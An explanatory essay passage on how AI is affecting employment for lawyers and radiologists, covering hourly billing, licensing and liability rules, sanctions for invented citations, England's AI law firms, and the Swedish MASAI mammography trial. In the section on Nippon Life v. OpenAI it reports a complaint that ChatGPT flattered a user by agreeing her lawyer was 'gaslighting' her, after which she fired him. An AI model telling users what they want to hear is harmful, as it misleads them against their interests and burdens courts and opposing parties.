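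Cheaper lawyers may also mean more cases. *AI and the law* (2024), a theoretical paper, predicts that more disputes will go to court instead of settling when it costs less to fight them. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel estimates that litigation could rise two- to fivefold, though Curl and colleagues call this estimate very rough. The number of judges would then limit how many cases could be heard. If plaintiffs face years of delay, many will settle or never sue, and some of the extra work for lawyers won't appear.

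### Paying lawyers by the hour

Most large law firms bill by the hour, which weakens their incentive to work faster. Suppose a contract takes ten hours at $600 an hour, so the firm earns $6,000. If AI cuts the work to six hours, the firm earns only $3,600 unless it finds four more hours of work or raises its rate to $1,000. If the firm charged a fixed fee of $6,000 instead, it would keep the whole saving. Hourly billing therefore slows the adoption of AI and gives firms a reason to spend the freed time on more research, drafting and review.

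Firms can save some time without losing revenue. They collect only about 85.6% of the value of associates' recorded work, according to LawNext (2026), because they write off time that clients wouldn't or didn't pay for. If AI removed only those unpaid hours, revenue would stay the same and associates could spend the time on paid work. Saving hours that clients do pay for would still conflict with hourly billing.

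Competition may not fix this, even though a firm that does the same work in fewer hours can charge less. Clients find legal work hard to judge even afterwards, because the outcome doesn't reliably show how good the lawyer was. Curl and colleagues argue that clients therefore rely on signs of quality such as a lawyer's law school, and that fear of having worse lawyers than the other side pushes up prices at the top of the market. A company with billions at stake in a merger has little reason to choose the cheapest adviser. In 2024 the median partner at a large firm charged $1,050 an hour, and some charged over $2,300.

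### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Many ordinary people never hire a lawyer. American debt-collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and over 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have little merit and responding is not complicated. These cases look like a large source of demand for cheaper legal help.

But someone sued for $1,500 won't pay a lawyer $1,300 for five hours' work at $260 an hour, the average rate in the Clio study. At $40 an hour the bill falls to $200, which might be worth paying. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whom Curl and colleagues cite, thinks large businesses could offer legal services for $30 to $50 an hour by sharing the cost of marketing, billing and administration. She estimates that small-firm lawyers effectively receive only $25 to $40 for each hour they work,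 so they needn't earn less at such prices.

It is much less certain that this demand would create jobs for lawyers. A debtor could ask a chatbot how to fill in the court's form without ever speaking to a lawyer. Rules on who may practise law discourage companies from offering such help, and limits on who may own a law firm discourage Hadfield's kind of business. If states relaxed only the rules on who may practise, AI providers might serve most of the new clients, and lawyers would gain mainly from cases that become complicated once a defendant responds.

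### Clients who want the savings for themselves

Clients could force law firms to change by taking work in-house, as the telecoms company AT&T is doing. In January 2026 it launched an in-house legal unit of about 38 people built around AI. It has since moved thousands of hours of law firms' work to the unit and plans to cut its list of national firms from about 30 to 18–20, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). LawFuel also reports that 70% of in-house lawyers expect AI to make their outside firms more productive, but only 6% think most of their firms deliver this.

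Still, 5,000 hours is less than a year's work for three associates at a large firm, where each may have a target of 1,900 hours. AT&T may also give more work to each firm that remains on its shorter list, so the total may not fall. But a client that has built its own AI unit knows how long a task should take, which makes it harder for a firm to bill ten hours for six hours' work.

When companies move legal work in-house, lawyers may not lose their jobs either. If a company hires three lawyers and stops using five at a law firm, the official count of legal-services jobs falls by five, although the profession has lost only two. Brown notes that corporate legal departments have been hiring, partly to save money. The legal-services total therefore already leaves out some of the growth in lawyers' jobs, and a future fall in it would overstate the losses.

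Fixed fees could have a larger effect on employment than in-house teams. A firm paid a fixed fee gains from every hour it saves, so firms that now tolerate slow work would try to eliminate it. Whether this led to fewer lawyers would depend on how much more work clients bought at lower fees. Clients are already looking for cheaper options. Brown cites a Reuters report that in the second half of 2025 they were more than twice as likely to seek out midsize firms as the 100 largest. So far this has mostly moved work between firms. Rose (2026) reports in *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms* that Britain's 100 largest firms are still growing too, although the ten largest are widening their lead over the rest.

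### Deals, disputes and the AI boom

The growth in legal work has obvious causes other than lawyers' use of AI. Thomson Reuters attributes the 2025 surge to trade wars, regulatory changes and geopolitical tension, all of which lead companies to seek legal advice. Mergers also contributed for part of the year, and hours on merger work were up 7.6% in the third quarter. In the fourth quarter, merger work slowed abruptly and bankruptcy work surged, but total demand still grew by 3.3%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q4 2025 LFFI* (2026). Large firms have specialists in both kinds of work, so their total hours are steadier than their hours on either one.

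Investment in AI has also created legal work. LawFuel reports that a meaningful part of legal demand in early 2026 came from matters such as building data centres and raising capital for them. This work does not depend on lawyers using AI, and it could disappear quickly if investors lost interest.

These causes probably explain most of the growth, but they could also hide some displacement. If AI had cut the time needed for each matter by 5% over the year, the 4.8% rise in hours at Wells Fargo's firms would mean the underlying work grew by about 10%. A 10% cut would mean growth of about 16%, which is hard to believe for an established industry even in a very good year. So AI has probably not yet cut the hours per matter by anything close to the gains in the student trial, either because lawyers use it too little or because they spend the saved time doing more work on each matter.

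A downturn would be a harder test of whether AI displaces lawyers. American legal employment stood at just under 1.18 million in May 2007 and took almost 15 years to recover after the financial crisis. Chatbots played no part in that slow recovery. A firm that saves time with AI can give its lawyers other work when there is plenty, but when work is scarce it has to choose between cutting staff and paying people who have too little to do. If it cuts staff, AI could allow it to take on more work in the recovery without rehiring as many people.

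## Licensing and liability in legal work

Strong demand is one reason lawyers have kept their jobs, and the law may be another. It could protect them through licensing, which controls who may do the work, and through liability, which holds someone responsible for the result. People often confuse the two. Someone who sells legal advice without a licence breaks a licensing rule even if the advice helps the client. A licensed lawyer who misses a deadline breaks no licensing rule but may have to compensate the client.

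A licensing rule can keep AI out of a task however good the AI becomes. Liability only makes mistakes expensive, so it becomes less of an obstacle as AI makes fewer of them.

### Who may give legal advice

Every American state bans the unauthorized practice of law, which roughly means doing legal work for other people without a licence. Definitions vary, but they usually include representing someone in court, drafting legal documents and giving legal advice.

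Anyone may provide general legal information. A website can explain how long defendants in debt lawsuits have to respond, and offer a blank form. Telling a particular defendant that the debt is too old to enforce, and filling in the form to say so, is legal advice, because it applies the law to that person's facts. Chatbots easily go from information to advice because users type in their own facts and ask what to do.

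Illinois has two statutes that restrict who may provide legal services (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). One from the mid-1800s bars unlicensed people from practising law, and one from 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. People may still represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not do the legal work for them.

Bans on the unauthorized practice of law mainly restrict companies that sell legal help directly to the public. They do little to stop a law firm from using AI to do the same work with fewer lawyers, because a lawyer can delegate work to software much as to an assistant.

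### What lawyers have to answer for

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted with changes. The rules require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the people who help them. In July 2024, the ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is influential but not binding.

The opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, but they don't have to be AI experts. Managers must set policies and train staff. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing the tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the work used to take.

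The amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller batch and found the summaries accurate, they may not need to read every contract. The duty of competence therefore doesn't always require lawyers to spend as much time checking the work as AI saves them.

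### A court filing from prompt to signature

Suppose someone sues a company in an American federal court, and the company's law firm uses AI to draft a motion to dismiss the case. The motion cites 20 earlier decisions and would take ten hours to write without AI. The times in the table are invented but plausible.

| Step | Does the law require a lawyer? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the facts and instructions | No, but the firm must protect confidential information | 30 minutes |
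| Generate the draft | No | Almost none |
| Check that the 20 decisions exist | No, but the lawyer who signs answers for mistakes | 40 minutes |
| Read the passages cited | No, but a prudent lawyer reads at least the important ones | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Settle the argument and advise the client | Yes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Sign | Yes | Almost none |

AI cuts the work from ten hours to six, and checking accounts for four of those six. Licensing rules require a lawyer for only an hour and a half. A paralegal could do most of the rest, and software can already look up whether a decision exists.

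Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a motion certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A company cannot represent itself in federal court, so a lawyer must sign its motions. An individual can sign their own motion without needing a lawyer at any step.

Skipping the checks is risky even when errors are rare. If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, a motion with 20 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^20). If the error rate per citation fell to 0.2%, that chance would fall to about 4%, but a lawyer who files 50 such motions a year would still file about two with errors.

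Lawyers also need to check the answers that specialised tools give. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that legal research systems that look up real sources still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Current products may do better, and not every error is an invented case. Some courts now state the duty to check explicitly, and one court's new rule requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

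### Sanctions for invented citations

The first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows that a lawyer's signature on a brief doesn't guarantee that the lawyer has checked it. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca didn't check the research.

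Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions cited in the brief, so the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They handed in texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions. A qualified person had signed the brief, which satisfied the licensing rule, but nobody had done the checking that the signature was supposed to guarantee.

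Such cases have multiplied. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it omits inventions that nobody noticed. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), it held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025. The total was 1,398 in May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had grown by about five a day to 2,184, including 1,492 American decisions, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill.

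Lawyers are a minority of those caught. Of the 50 newest decisions in the May version, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Charlotin lists financial penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 for nine of the lawyers, and none for the people representing themselves. Three of the 18 lawyers had used LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products made for legal work.

Fines alone are probably too small to make lawyers check AI output. On a fixed-fee case, skipping four hours of checking at $300 an hour saves $1,200, while a one-in-ten chance of a $2,500 fine costs $250 on average. The threat to a lawyer's career is more serious. In the case with the $17,200 penalty, Alabama's supreme court also restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the matter to the bar, which can discipline lawyers. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six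 months and threw out the trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on AI.

Licensing therefore strengthens liability, because a regulator can threaten to take a lawyer's licence away. A chatbot has no licence to lose.

### Malpractice claims and insurance

Sanctions mainly protect the courts. A client who has lost money because of a lawyer's mistake can sue for malpractice, but usually has to prove that the work fell below a reasonable standard and that the outcome would have been better without the mistake. The claim could be large if a judge dismisses a strong case because of an invented citation, but the client may have little to claim if the judge spots the citation and lets the lawyer correct it.

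Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. Oregon and Idaho are exceptions. In England and Wales, every law firm must have a minimum level of cover.

Under the ABA's model rules, lawyers may not make clients give up future malpractice claims unless the clients have separate legal advice. Software companies, by contrast, commonly limit their liability in their terms of use. A business that hires a law firm therefore gets both a document and someone to hold responsible for it. This gives clients a reason to keep paying law firms even when AI does most of the work, but the firm needs only enough people to make the malpractice risk acceptable.

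### What happened when Arizona and Utah relaxed their rules

The ABA's Model Rule 5.4 forbids lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers and forbids non-lawyers from owning law firms. Supporters want to protect lawyers' judgement from investors who care only about profit. Critics say it keeps out the money and technical skill needed to make legal help cheaper.

Arizona abolished its version of the rule and since 2021 has licensed "alternative business structures", which are law firms with non-lawyer owners. It approved 15 in the programme's first full year, according to Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*. The *Committee on Alternative Business Structures Calendar Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 114 active firms at the end of 2024, and The Washington Times (2026) put total approvals at more than 150 in April 2026.

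The firms have not mainly served the local people the court meant to help with divorces, debts and evictions. Many investors came for mass injury lawsuits, in which thousands of people sue the same company. An *Arizona Republic* investigation found that many firms operated more like call centres, advertising for clients and passing them to lawyers in other states. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the state's judicial council voted to require the firms to provide legal services themselves and to serve at least some people in Arizona. The need for such a rule suggests that the programme had done little to lower prices in Arizona. In *New report on Arizona program on alternative business structures* (2026), the legal-ethics blogger bernabepr interprets several years of data as showing higher profits for the people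 involved, but not necessarily more affordable help.

Studies disagree about whether the programme has harmed clients. The *Republic* found that clients or others had accused 10% of licensees of mishandling cases, misleading clients or defrauding consumers. A 2025 report from Stanford Law School found that only two firms had faced disciplinary proceedings. The Stanford report relied mainly on formal complaints, while the newspaper interviewed clients and read court records, so both figures can be right. An accusation doesn't prove misconduct, but many wronged clients never file a formal complaint.

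Utah went further in 2020 with its "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved businesses could work outside the normal rules, including the ban on unauthorized practice and the ownership rule. The trial could therefore have tested whether software would replace lawyers. But the programme stayed much smaller than Arizona's, and Utah has since tightened vetting of applicants and focused the programme on people who lack legal help. The Stanford report found little or no evidence of harm to consumers in either state.

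Arizona's reform is a weak test of whether licensing protects lawyers from AI, because it changed who may own a law firm but still left the legal work to qualified people. An investor who buys an Arizona firm can pay for better software, but the partners of an ordinary firm can do that too.

### England's AI-based law firm

England is a better test because its licensing rules are narrower. The law reserves a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking for a client in most courts, for authorised people. Anyone may sell most other legal advice, although immigration advice has its own rules. Non-lawyers may also own law firms.

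In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The client uploads invoices and contracts, and the system drafts letters, claims and witness statements. It cannot suggest case law, where the risk of made-up cases is high, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

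Garfield, an AI-driven law firm, charges from £2 for a polite reminder letter, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that by the middle of 2026 clients had started more than 600 claims, and that the firm said it had recovered or resolved over £500,000. The county courts receive well over a million claims a year, so Garfield is still far too small to affect lawyers' employment.

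In Garfield's first trial, Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield handled the case from the first letter to the trial documents, but hired a barrister to argue it in court. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reported that the client paid less than $1,000 and that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. The claim about oversight is doubtful, because Garfield's co-founder Philip Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer checks documents written by the language model before they go out.

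Some of Garfield's work is probably new, because small businesses often gave up on debts that cost too much to pursue. But Young also says that law firms see the system as a way to handle more claims without recruiting, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

A second firm, LawFairy, is less of a test of modern AI because it follows immigration rules that people have written into software, and uses generative AI only to support the interface. It charges £149 for an assessment and refers clients to a human solicitor when they need one. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes its first completed case, which involved a Swiss man whose previous adviser had chosen the wrong type of visa. LawFairy identified the right one, but a solicitor found further problems and took the application through to approval.

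### One responsible lawyer and many helpers

An English dispute over legal fees bore closely on how many people a licensing rule protects. In September 2025 the High Court ruled in *Mazur* that people without authorisation could not conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes law firms' fear that routine delegation might be a crime.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in March 2026. *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026) quotes the passage that allows an unauthorised person to perform any of the tasks as long as an authorised person keeps responsibility for them. The case was about human staff, and a court could treat software differently. But the SRA's approval of Garfield rests on a similar arrangement, in which named solicitors answer for work they did not do themselves.

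Under the High Court's version of the licensing rule, a firm with ten unqualified case handlers might have had to replace them with qualified people. Under the current version, one solicitor can answer for all ten, and the firm can replace some of them with AI without breaking the rule, as long as the solicitor can responsibly supervise all the work.

### Lawsuits and bills about chatbots

American rules on the unauthorized practice of law now face a test in court. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026, seeking $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon says that Graciela Dela Torre wanted to reopen a disability claim she had settled, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. She asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her, and when it answered yes, she fired her lawyers and used it to represent herself.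 According to the complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions in the old case and then started a new one.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre to abuse the courts. OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that users are responsible for how they use ChatGPT and that a program that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant and is responsible for its product. The case was still pending in October. Kalish notes that Nippon relies on the older Illinois statute, written for unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 ban on corporate legal services seems the more obvious fit.

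If Nippon wins, AI companies could respond by making their chatbots refuse legal questions. Some users would then hire lawyers, but many would go without help. The effect on lawyers' jobs is unclear, because chatbots also create legal work. Nippon says it spent heavily responding to Dela Torre's filings. Two studies cited by Kalish found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, and the other side often has to pay a lawyer to answer such filings.

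A New York bill, S7263, would ban chatbot operators from giving substantive advice in law and several other professions if the same advice from a person would count as unauthorized practice. Users could sue for the damage they suffered, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence, as Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains. A company that only licenses its model to an operator would be exempt. The bill had reached the Senate Rules Committee by June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*.

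The bill would bar chatbot operators from letting their chatbots give any substantive advice, whereas a lawyer may give such advice and is liable only if it is careless.

### Consumer protection and protectionism

Licensing is meant to protect clients, most of whom cannot tell good legal work from bad and may find out only after losing a home or the right to stay in a country. Lawyers must train to get a licence, and a regulator can take it away if they prove dishonest or incompetent. They must also keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre's case is a good example, because the licensed lawyer gave her accurate but unwelcome advice while the chatbot told her what she wanted to hear.

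This argument is old. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court justified its licensing rule as protecting clients from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But many states at the time let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana to every voter in 1851. The Illinois ban on corporate legal services came only after companies had begun competing with lawyers for paperwork outside the courts, which makes the ban easier to see as protection for the profession.

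Critics add that people without access to an unlicensed helper often get no help at all. Most people who lose debt lawsuits by default never had a lawyer. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time may be worse than a good lawyer but much better than ignoring the lawsuit. LawFairy's first client found that licensed and regulated advisers also make mistakes.

Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. A trial lawyers' association supports a Colorado bill against firms like Arizona's, which would compete with its members. But the state's Chamber of Commerce also backs the bill, because it worries that investors will make lawsuits more expensive for businesses. On balance, the argument that restrictions protect people is strongest for irreversible decisions and work done in a client's name, and weakest for bans on explaining a simple form to someone who would otherwise get no help. Making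 providers liable for careless advice would address much of the danger without banning the advice.

### How many jobs the rules protect

Licensing probably explains only a small part of why lawyers' employment has held up. Few software engineers need a license, and their employment has held up too. England lets anyone sell most kinds of legal advice, yet it has a record number of solicitors. American companies are generally allowed to have their own staff write contracts with AI, but they have kept buying more hours from law firms at higher prices.

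The contrast between lawyers and paralegals fits the licensing explanation better. They work in the same firms, but paralegals, who don't need a licence, have the weaker outlook. However, paralegals also do more of the document work that AI does well, so their outlook would probably be weaker even if lawyers didn't need a licence either.

Liability has a broader effect, because it applies to every filing and gives firms a reason to pay for checking. In the motion to dismiss, that checking takes up to four of the six hours that remain. This protection for lawyers' work is temporary if the tools keep improving. Once lawyers could reasonably rely on the citations, the work would take about two hours instead of the original ten, even though a licensed lawyer would still sign every motion.

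Licensing could therefore matter more in future than it does now. As long as AI makes serious mistakes, firms want people to check its work whatever the rules say. Young says that people rarely need to correct Garfield's documents, and that human review may soon add more risk than it removes. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, such a firm would need only the lawyers the law requires for this work. Neither the ABA's model rules nor the test in *Mazur* limits how many cases one lawyer may be responsible for.

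## Radiologists: ten years after a forecast of replacement

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would soon outperform them and that people should stop training new ones. The United States now has more radiologists than it did then, and hospitals are struggling to hire enough.

### What Hinton said

Speaking at a conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition and chatbots, would outperform them within five years. A longer version of the quotation, in *Is the singularity near*, adds "It might be ten years", but both deadlines have now passed.

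The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could learn to read scans, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do and on how hospitals work, which he knew much less about. Training takes five or six years, so a hospital that had followed the advice would have started to run short of new radiologists around 2022.

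In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that the forecast had been too broad and should have covered only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In June 2026 he gave two reasons for the mistake in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026): faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, a forecast that is much harder to prove wrong because it has no deadline, but he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

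### Jobs, pay and training places

The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff much faster, by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiologist jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, as CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports.

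Headcount is an imperfect measure of demand for radiologists, because training places limit how many can enter the profession. If demand fell, headcount could keep rising for years as trainees qualified. Pay and vacancies change sooner, and both suggest strong demand. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job adverts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

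Hospitals are also training more radiologists. They offered a record 1,478 training places in 2026, 5% more than a year earlier, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), and filled about 98% of them (AuntMinnie, 2026). But applications for the main type of training place have fallen by 14% since 2023, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026* (2026). One radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement may put students off and make the shortage worse.

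### Over a thousand products, most of them narrow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software can go on sale. Its September 2026 list of AI devices has 1,614 entries, and about 1,230 of them (76%) are for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

FDA clearance is a low bar for most of these products. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices on the list at the end of 2025 had come through a streamlined process. In this process, a company mainly has to show that its product is similar to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Only three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or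 hospital readmissions.

*AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article by the researcher Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*, explains why the many AI products for radiology have replaced so few radiologists. Most are designed to detect one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest scan. To cover a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of products, and for many scans none exists. About 60% of the products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans.

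Products have become broader since Mousa wrote. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes an FDA-cleared product that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. The FDA has also given Aidoc's system for drafting chest X-ray reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not clearance (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The narrowness of AI products is therefore becoming a weaker explanation for why they have not replaced radiologists.

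### Good test scores, worse results in hospitals

In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it wasn't trained on. Hospitals use different equipment and settings, and developers tend to train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Among products cleared in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

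Even a small rise in errors can cancel out the time a tool saves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and a tool finds 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The radiologist gets 67 alerts, of which 49 are false. If the false-alarm rate rises to 15% in a new hospital, the radiologist has to dismiss 147 false alerts and still read all 1,000 scans. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that such tools can slow radiologists down for this reason.

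American hospitals have already widely adopted one disappointing technology, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram to use it, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms. Yet clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software found about half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68%. Many of those using it seemed to treat an unmarked image as healthy. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

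### Approval, insurance and payment

Stricter rules apply when no doctor reads the scan. The FDA requires the maker of an autonomous product to show that the product will reject images it can't analyze, such as blurred ones. In 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic eye disease, but only for adults not already diagnosed with it. If the photographs are poor, IDx-DR must refer the patient to a specialist.

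Insurance is another obstacle. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Insurers fear that one software fault could harm many patients before anyone notices. The maker of IDx-DR solved this problem by agreeing to compensate clinics for errors if they use the product as the FDA prescribes. Other companies could do the same if they trusted their products enough to accept the cost.

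Payment rules may have the largest effect on a hospital's budget. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read these patients' scans alone would save radiologists' time but would not be paid for the scans.

As in law, such rules keep a qualified person involved but don't determine how many a hospital needs. Either AI saved little time, or something else must have absorbed the time it saved.

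### The rest of the job and the growing number of scans

A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests. As with software engineers, having this mix of tasks protects radiologists' jobs only partly. If AI did all the interpretation instantly, a hospital with 100 radiologists could handle the same number of scans with 64.

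The 36% figure also doesn't fit radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans. Rad AI co-founder Jeff Chang used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift. AI that reads scans well would threaten that kind of job much sooner than one spent partly with patients.

Current tools save only a small part of reading time. Chang's company says its software, which writes the conclusions of reports, saves close to an hour per shift, or about 10% of a ten-hour shift. But radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so even if each scan took 10% less time, the total work would still have grown by about 12% (1.25 × 0.9 ≈ 1.12). The number of radiologists has grown by only about 1% a year, so savings of this size can't end the shortage.

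It is less clear whether AI caused any of the growth in scans. Hinton and Mousa both argue that demand for scans is elastic, and Mousa's best evidence comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The time taken to report on emergency patients fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose 60%, and according to Mousa, no radiologists were laid off.

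The episode shows that the number of scans can grow fast enough to offset a large gain in productivity. Cheaper reading may not have caused that growth, since scanners also got faster and better in those years. Patients with insurance pay little of the price, so they and their doctors probably responded more to shorter waits than to lower prices. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) links the more recent growth to an ageing population and rising cancer rates, which would have led to more scans even without AI. Only about 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024, which also makes it an unlikely main cause.

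### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that AI can replace some of radiologists' reading comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

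1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to look at only after reading the images themselves.
4. Radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The last row of the table comes from a two-year follow-up and counts cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives these numbers.

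| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) ruled out an increase of more than 18%, which was enough to meet the trial's safety target. American clinics adopted the older software without such a result.

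The trial does not show that AI can work alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Radiologists also often overruled the AI. It flagged about 1% of examinations as the most suspicious, and radiologists called back only 39% of the women in that group.

### Why 44% fewer readings did not mean fewer radiologists

The 44% reduction applies only to the reading of screening mammograms, which is a quick task. The trial didn't measure hours, but if each reading takes a minute, the 48,444 readings saved come to about 800 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one full-time radiologist. At three minutes each, they come to about a year and a half. The trial lasted 20 months and involved 16 radiologists, so even the higher figure is a small share of their total working time.

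Breast radiologists are also scarce in Sweden, so hospitals have other work for them. Gommers says in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and might shorten patients' waits. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. Denmark's Capital Region already uses it, and the reading workload there fell by 33.5%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

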